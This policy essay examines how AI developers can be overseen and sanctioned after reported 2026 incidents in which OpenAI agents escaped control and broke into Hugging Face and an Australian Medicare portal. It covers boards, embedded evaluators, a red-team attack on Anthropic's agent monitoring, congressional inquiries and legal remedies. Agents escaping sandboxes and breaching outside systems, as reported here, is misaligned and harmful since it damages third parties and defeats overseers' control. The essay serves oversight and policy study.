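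Two new directors then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of their conclusions in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the company's finances. They also found that the old board had rushed the decision, without a full inquiry or a hearing for Altman. Because OpenAI has not published the full report, and the directors who commissioned it had joined under the deal for Altman's return, the summary is better evidence about that board's procedure than about Altman.

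The board had enough votes to remove Altman but no evidence to show the people affected. According to press reports at the time, even Shear was ready to leave unless the directors documented their reasons. The directors had a reason for secrecy, since Altman could have rallied staff and investors against an open inquiry. They could have addressed that risk by putting him on leave for a few weeks while outside lawyers examined specific complaints. Staff might have revolted anyway, but a leave with an end date would have given them some reason to wait.

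### OpenAI: a foundation that appoints the directors

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, partly under pressure from investors, including the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which could have cut its planned investment if the company had not restructured by the end of that year. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public mission. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares. It alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

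The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states and could have challenged OpenAI's reorganisation in court. They let it go ahead after the company gave them written undertakings. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. OpenAI must also give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

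The undertakings set no standard of evidence for halting a release, so the committee could halt one on suspicion. That is sensible because it can reverse the decision the following week. But the committee depends on the company for information, and leaders who had not grasped the extent of the agents' activity in early July 2026 could hardly have briefed it properly. The power to halt a release would also not have helped with an internal prototype, so the committee would have had to rely on its vaguer power to require safeguards.

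The Foundation seems less likely to dismiss the company's directors. When the reorganisation took effect, every member of the Foundation's board except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board, so they would have been dismissing themselves. OpenAI undertook to have at least two Foundation directors without a seat on the company's board within a year, but two would still be a small minority.

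The attorneys general are more likely to challenge the developers. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. He called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Anthropic: trustees who choose most of the board

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, starting with one and rising to a majority within four years. Directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic picked the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

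The trustees cannot halt a model or dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. This process would be slow in an emergency, such as an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described this as a failsafe for an experimental arrangement. The required share rises as the Trust gains power, though the 2023 announcement did not give the percentages. The investors whom the Trust may have to overrule can therefore weaken it if enough of them agree.

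Anthropic's planned share listing would probably make that supermajority harder to assemble, unless a few holders kept most of the votes. It would also make it easier to sue the directors. Delaware law lets stockholders sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against the mission, but in a private company they must hold 2 per cent of the shares, a stake worth $20 billion if the company is worth $1 trillion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. The directors would still win most such cases, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. New shareholders may also care more about returns than about the mission.

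### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

After the July break-in, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate what its agents had done, though no law required it to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the terms. The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

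METR and Redwood's findings came out alongside OpenAI's own report, so the public had a second account to compare with the company's. But the investigators had no independent way to confirm that OpenAI had shown them everything. They could only ask for material, whereas the accountant who examined Wirecard's audits was backed by a parliamentary committee with a legal right to the papers. They were also looking at how the agents had behaved, and a company that invites investigators can limit them to that question and keep them from examining which manager ignored a warning.

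In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about. One person had found faults that the company could fix at once, before anything had gone wrong. This is a good argument for making such visits routine, although METR examined only a small part of Anthropic's operations.

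### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

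The Accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies, as the National Law Review points out. It does not define an independent auditor or require anyone to publish an audit, so each company can choose its auditor, pay it and keep the results to itself. The FTC might treat a false claim of compliance as deception, but a company that quietly does the minimum would face little risk of a penalty. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

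Administration officials met the companies again on 3 December and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement. By 31 December the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they will introduce controls that stop models from unexpectedly getting into other systems. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

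The dates are an improvement because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor. But oddly, the companies have to hire auditors up to a month before they must settle the standards that the auditors will check. The companies also write those standards themselves, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets its own undemanding rules.

### Outsiders with a desk in the building

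In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became the first to promise embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made the same promise. Bank examiners have long worked this way, but they are authorized by statute.

Anthropic began an independent evaluation arrangement with a team from METR in October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. METR's six researchers have company laptops and office space, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Others have less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels, such as the biosafety group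 SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. Apollo Research will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model gets rewards for good results. Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire studies what happens inside models as they train.

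Charnock and colleagues published their recommendations before either Anthropic or OpenAI had announced its terms. The table compares the recommendations with METR's arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI.

| Question | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long? | Continuously | Ongoing | Four months |
| Which staff can they talk to? | The same access as employees who do similar work | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request |
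| What do they publish? | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Their own assessments of risks, incidents and practices | Two reports |
| What can the company remove? | Only sensitive information, under a narrow right | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

In both arrangements, the evaluators can tell readers that the company has removed something. Apollo considers this right essential (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). It matters because OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though not merely because it is unfavourable (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

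OpenAI's rule on conversations is more restrictive. Apollo may not publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over early warnings from staff, the kind of evidence that mattered in the summer.

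Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, even if they plausibly satisfy the Accord. He is right about the promise, because needing approval to speak to most colleagues would keep an employee from getting much done.

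He also doubts that Goodfire's work counts as an outside assessment, since its main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, whether or not it acts on that reason.

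Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to approach an evaluator.

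Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators first examine how a developer monitors the agents it uses internally, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended. Examining the monitoring includes checking whether someone senior reviews the alarms, which OpenAI failed to ensure between May and July. A serious incident should lead to a targeted investigation on terms agreed in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate access during a crisis.

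Charnock and colleagues also recommend that a senior employee be required to respond to the findings. Unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's safety committee, which can halt a release, or Anthropic's Trust, which can only change the board. Eventually, they want the most serious concerns to go to a government body if the company's own bodies have failed to deal with them.

Developers have reasons for caution. Evaluators on site will come across trade secrets by accident, and a damaging report could be used against the developer in a lawsuit. Vetting, supervision and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor reduce the risk to trade secrets. The risk of lawsuits is harder to remove without also cutting the report's useful findings.

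### Giving an outsider the power to stop a model

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that an evaluator with a desk at the company, an access pass and the right to publish is still only an auditor. Unlike a bank supervisor, they write, it cannot order a halt and can lose its funding if the company dislikes its conclusions.

They propose to add that power by contract, without waiting for a law. The developer would agree to a short published list of actions that a supervisor may halt:

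- starting a training run above a stated amount of computation
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting agents operate outside a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a developer tests them

A concern would go to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. One person would have the power to stop and would not report to the chief executive.

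Read literally, the list would not have covered the break-in, because nobody at OpenAI decided to let the agents out and so the supervisor would have had no decision to halt. The contract would also need to let the supervisor suspend tests when agents get out on their own.

Funding is the next difficulty. Rosenbacke and colleagues want all participating developers to pay into a common fund, so that no company pays the people who examine it. An independent body would run the fund, but nobody has set up that body. A large contributor could still threaten to leave. Competition authorities might also ask why rivals had created a body that can delay each other's products.

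The developer must not be able to appoint or dismiss the supervisor, because it could then remove a supervisor who used the power to stop. If the independent body appoints and dismisses the supervisor instead, someone must still appoint that body. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that there is "no last checker". They suggest fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the developer. These rules would reduce the supervisor's dependence on the developer but not end it.

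A contract is also easy to leave. A developer that could lose years of work to a stop might withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers will refuse to deal with developers that have no supervisor. They would also delay the stops on training and release until a set number of developers have signed, because a company that bound itself alone would fall behind.

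Even a developer that stays in the contract might ignore an order to stop. The usual remedy for breach of contract is compensation for the other side's loss, and a supervisor loses nothing when a developer starts a training run. The parties could agree in advance on a large payment, though American courts may refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a punishment. The special shares that Anthropic's Trust holds may be a better model. Delaware law lets a company create a class of shares with a veto over listed decisions, and the company normally cannot remove the veto without the holders' consent. A supervisor with such a share could ask a court to order the directors to comply.

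Rosenbacke and colleagues leave open how much evidence a stop should require and how long it should last. They suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend, a fast appeal, and a written record of every decision not to act. The threshold has to be low enough for the supervisor to act before the facts are clear, but a supervisor who halts a training run worth billions will face the same staff and investors who defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, and they will want to see the reasons the same day.

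## Which powers over public officials carry over to private companies

A minister or a judge holds power on the public's behalf, so the public can take back the office without taking anything the person owns. A company has its own property and rights, answers to its owners, and holds no public office that could be taken back. After South Korea's Constitutional Court removed President Yoon, voters elected a successor 60 days later. But if a court closed OpenAI, customers would lose a service, staff would lose their jobs, and somebody would have to decide who got the models.

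Legislatures can still investigate companies much as they investigate officials. They have far less freedom to punish them.

### Calling a private company before Congress

The US Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, and the courts worked out their limits largely in disputes between Congress and private citizens. In 1876 the House of Representatives was investigating a Washington property partnership linked to a failed bank that owed the government money. Hallet Kilbourn, a property broker, refused to name the partners or hand over records, and the House jailed him for 45 days. In *Kilbourn v. Thompson* (1881) the Supreme Court ruled that the House had no right to jail him. It reasoned that the House was doing a court's job, because a bankruptcy court was already dealing with the debt and the inquiry could not lead to a law. The justices wrote that Congress had no "general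 power of making inquiry into the private affairs of the citizen".

*McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) kept most companies within reach of congressional investigations. A Senate committee was examining how Harry Daugherty had run the Justice Department as attorney general, and it twice subpoenaed his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio. Mally ignored both subpoenas, and the Senate had him arrested. The Supreme Court sided with the Senate, because Congress needs information to write laws and may compel private people to supply it. The justices presumed that the Senate wanted the information for legislation, although it had not said so.

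Since then the main test has been whether an inquiry could help Congress legislate. *Watkins v. United States* (1957) added that Congress may not expose people merely for exposure's sake, and that a witness must be able to tell what the questions are about. But judges do not examine the members' motives, and an inquiry need not end in a law. Questions about the Hugging Face break-in would easily pass the test while the FRONTIER Act is before the House. They would pass even if OpenAI had never taken public money, a factor the German court relied on in the Neue Heimat case.

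In some ways a company is easier to investigate than an official. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a company, but the law allowing this excludes most disputes with executive-branch officials acting in their official capacity. A company cannot claim executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications secret. It also has no right to silence, though its executives do. In March 2016 senators voted 96 to 0 to sue the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising site under investigation over sex trafficking, to enforce a subpoena. Less than five months later, a judge ordered him to hand over documents.

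### What legislators got from OpenAI

Josh Hawley's Senate inquiry, opened in September 2026, could fill a gap left by METR and Redwood Research, which had mainly examined the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July and did not establish when OpenAI learned of it. Hawley also complained that the researchers could not query the internal model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

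Senate rules allow subcommittees to issue subpoenas, but Hawley sent a letter. OpenAI responded publicly that it had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report (*Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach*, Business Standard, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, separately asked the company to let federal cybersecurity agencies assess the risks of its models, but he had no means of requiring it.

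A request from House members may obtain little. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI provided only some of the logs they had requested, a week late. Casar wrote in his follow-up letter that the reply pointed to a conference talk, a blog post, technical reports and the outside assessments, and that supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

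The members with better access to subpoenas also chose to ask for voluntary answers. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, signed the 31 July letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats published. Mother Jones regards the Senate inquiry as a mild concession to public opposition rather than a path to regulation. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the magazine's doubts about voluntary answers are reasonable after what happened in August.

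*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) points out that Democrats take control of both chambers, and of the subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. In most House committees the chair can issue a subpoena alone. A request that OpenAI could partly ignore in August could therefore become a subpoena in January because one party won an election, without any new evidence. Hawley will also lose his chairmanship then, and his successor may drop the inquiry. Germany's quarter rule was meant to keep inquiries from depending on the majority.

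A committee chair can also use an inquiry to discourage a company from cooperating with other overseers. In November 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded information from Sam Altman about OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments. Jordan feared that those governments' rules would limit Americans' speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI's CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025).

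Australian legislators got an OpenAI executive to answer questions in public. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) describes how both houses of parliament set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August 2026, after the government agreed to an opposition proposal. In late September the prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run for Medicare, the public health insurance system. Sam Altman declined to appear before the committee and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to Sydney on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

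The committee probably could not have forced Altman to appear. In theory, the Australian Senate can jail someone for contempt for up to six months, but its committees cannot formally summon a person who is abroad. In 2023, this limit protected Alan Joyce, the former head of the airline Qantas, while he stayed overseas, The New Daily (2023) reported.

Kwon apologised. He agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that he also said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and would support a legal duty to disclose incidents. These public commitments are useful, but members can do little to check them in a hearing.

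The most revealing documents came from the government, through Parliament's power over its own ministers. On 23 November a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. They exposed delays by both OpenAI and the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the chronology. The agent, asked to research medical spending, got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not email the agency responsible until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it.

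The committee has since made 46 recommendations, and on 10 November the government announced plans for mandatory safety requirements and a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) notes that none of this changes the law yet. One recommendation would stop regulators from using certain information a company was required to report as grounds for penalising it, though they could still penalise it after an independent investigation. This should make companies more candid, but regulators would need independent access to the logs to prove what the company had already told them.

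### Why Congress cannot convict a company

Impeachment lets legislators remove an official by vote, but it applies only to people in office, and the Senate can only remove them and bar them from holding office again. Congress can't avoid that procedure by passing an ordinary law, because the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person without a trial. The Supreme Court applied this ban in *United States v. Lovett* (1946), when it struck down a law that cut off the pay of three named government employees whom a House committee considered subversive.

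The US Constitution bans bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. To apply the ban, courts ask whether a law singles somebody out and whether it punishes them. To decide whether it punishes, they compare it with historical punishments, look for a purpose other than punishment, and check the legislative record for signs that legislators meant to punish. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban protects companies, but lower courts have held or assumed that it does.

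Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, challenged a 2017 law that banned federal agencies from using its products, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2018. The court reasoned that Congress had a plausible reason to protect government computers from Russian spying, and that the company could still sell to everyone else. A trial court in Texas used similar reasoning in 2020 to reject a challenge by Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Congress had barred agencies from buying Huawei's equipment and from dealing with many contractors that relied on it.

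A law that names a company can go well beyond government purchasing. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban on the app. The court found that the law was not a punishment, because it aimed to prevent future harm and ByteDance could comply by selling.

Companies sometimes win court challenges to laws that punish them. After a leak shut down one of Consolidated Edison's nuclear reactors in 2000, New York passed a law stopping the company from charging customers for the replacement electricity. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2002 because the legislature had declared the company at fault and made it pay.

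Congress could probably stop federal agencies from using OpenAI's agents because they might escape again, but courts would almost certainly strike down a law fining OpenAI for the July break-in. To punish break-ins, Congress would have to write a general rule that applies only to later conduct and leave the courts to decide who had broken it. Germany's Basic Law also requires laws that restrict basic rights to apply generally, but a British court could not strike down an act of Parliament that punished one company.

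### Substitutes for removal

| Measure | Law it needs | Who bears most of the harm | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a model | A statute such as the EU's AI Act | The developer and its customers | Yes, apart from lost time and sales |
| Bar a manager | A statute on fitness for the post | The manager | Partly, since someone else may have the job |
| Revoke a licence | A licensing law, which most countries lack for AI developers | Staff, customers and investors | Only if the company survives |
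| Revoke a charter | Company law and normally a court order | Staff, customers and investors | Rarely |
| Appoint a monitor | A settlement or court order | The company, which pays | Yes |
| Appoint a receiver to run the company | A court order | The owners, who lose control | Partly, since sales are usually final |
| Exclude a supplier from public contracts | Procurement law | The company and the agencies that use its products | Yes |

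Restricting a model comes closest to removing the source of danger. The United States has no general law for doing this, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* identifies some partial powers. The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report on training and safety tests. In theory, a president could also use the act to steer scarce chips towards companies that met safety conditions, but no president has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War. Export controls can stop a developer from sending an unpublished model abroad without a licence. None of these powers was designed for an agent that escapes from a test inside the country.

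In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a missing "power to stop" among ten gaps in the law. The committee wants a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing and suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. These powers would cover a prototype like OpenAI's. No regulator can reliably recall a model once people have copied it widely, so any restriction on a model whose weights anyone can download has to come before its release.

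The main attraction of barring a manager is that it penalizes the person responsible, but someone must first prove who that was. A Dutch court can dismiss a director but cannot stop them from taking a post at another company. American courts can ban a person from running any listed company after a securities fraud. An executive could therefore be banned for misleading investors about an escaped AI agent, but might keep their job after carelessly letting it escape. Congress could fix this with a general test of fitness, but it could not pass a law against the specific executives it blames.

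A government can revoke a licence only if the company holds one. Australia's committee recommended licensing AI infrastructure such as large data centres, but the licence would mainly concern electricity, water and location, and closing a data centre would also stop the work of every other customer using it. Revoking a developer's charter would dissolve the company, and whoever wound it up would normally sell its models to pay creditors. The buyer might be less careful than the original developer, so the court's order would need to cover what happened to the weights.

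A monitor does much less damage. Under Microsoft's antitrust settlement, a committee of three technical experts monitored the company's compliance from 2002 to 2011. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. The settlement gave them offices on Microsoft's campus and access to its staff and source code, which is close to what embedded evaluators want from AI developers. A judge could enforce the committee's access, whereas an embedded evaluator can rely only on the developer's promise. Government lawyers could not use the committee's findings as evidence against Microsoft, but they could return to court with evidence of their own.

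A receiver takes over a company's management entirely. American courts appoint one mostly when a company is insolvent, fraudulent or defying orders. A court that put a receiver in charge of a frontier developer would need to keep the company's engineers, because without them the receiver could not tell which systems were safe to run.

Existing US federal rules let agencies exclude an irresponsible contractor from public contracts, usually for up to three years. They may do this to protect the government, but not to punish the contractor. Agencies may find exclusion hard to carry through. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the government barred BP from new contracts for more than 15 months, but the company kept supplying fuel to the military under existing ones. Officials can also use exclusion for the wrong reasons. In early 2026, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain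 risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued.

### Should developers be treated more like public institutions?

In June 2026 Altman told leaders at the G7 summit, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). The same worry could support treating developers like public institutions. A few executives decide which models are safe enough to run, and many of the people at risk never bought the product. Australians whose government uses Medicare's website had no more say over OpenAI's tests than over a foreign ministry.

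American law has some precedent for extending public control to private companies. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court let the state cap the prices charged by Chicago's grain warehouses, which remained privately owned. A handful of firms controlled the warehouses, and farmers across the Midwest could hardly avoid using them. The court held that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control of that use.

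There are good arguments against going further and treating a developer as part of the government. A developer cannot tax or arrest anyone, and dissatisfied customers can leave. Public status could also make safety harder. The First Amendment limits how American public bodies may treat speech, so a developer bound by the same limits might have to defend in court its refusal to answer a dangerous question. Public status can also protect an institution, since governments have legal immunities that companies lack and a state rarely lets its own institutions fail.

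The critics are right about legal status, but customers' freedom to leave does not protect a company like Hugging Face, which was attacked by a model it had not chosen to use. It would be better to leave developers in private hands and attach public duties to the dangerous activity, above all keeping records and answering an investigator's questions. A small developer running a dangerous test would then have the same duties as a large one.

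### Can a state punish a company it depends on?

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments depend on the AI companies they regulate to run government operations and, in some cases, for investments and taxes. A developer that knows this may doubt that the government would carry out a severe threat.

Prosecutors learned how much harm a severe threat can do from the case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms and the auditor of the energy company Enron. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the firm with obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. Clients began leaving at once. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron. The court fined it only $500,000. In 2005 the Supreme Court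 unanimously overturned the conviction because the jury had received faulty instructions, but by then little of the firm remained.

Prosecutors have since used deferred prosecution much more often. They file a charge but agree to drop it after a few years if the company pays, reforms and, often, accepts a monitor. In 2005 KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million under such an agreement. A conviction might have left three large firms instead of four.

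A company that nobody can replace may escape conviction. Boeing, one of the two main makers of large airliners and a major military supplier, made a deferred prosecution agreement in 2021 over two crashes that killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement. The department then negotiated another deal, and a judge dismissed the charge at the department's request in November 2025.

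But Andersen may be a misleading precedent. An auditor depends on its reputation, and Andersen could not go on auditing listed companies after a conviction. In 2013, the legal scholar Gabriel Markoff studied listed companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had failed because of the conviction. Prosecutors choose which companies to charge, so these may have been the ones most likely to survive. Still, his result suggests that governments overestimate the risk that a conviction will destroy a company.

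An AI developer would be somewhere between Andersen and Boeing in how easily it could be replaced. Customers can switch to another model more easily than an airline can change its fleet, so a developer could quickly lose much of its business if it were criminally charged. For the same reason, the government could replace one developer more easily than it could replace Boeing. Replacing a developer would be harder if its models were far ahead of the others, or if military systems had been built around them.

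Even without such dependence, political ties can weaken a threat to remove a chief executive, because a government that has helped a company keep its chief executive will struggle to make the threat believable. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive. Its board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to Hendrix and Jackson. Members of both parties demanded to know who had intervened.

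Ayres and Braithwaite's case for intermediate sanctions applies here too. Suppose closing a developer would do the public 50 units of harm and prevent 20 units of future harm, while suspending its riskiest tests would do 2 units of harm and prevent 15. The developer can safely ignore a threat of closure but not a threat of suspension. Italy's four-week restriction on ChatGPT worked partly because Italy could tolerate keeping it in place. Governments can also make the larger threats more credible by buying from at least two developers and regularly testing whether their agencies can switch between them.
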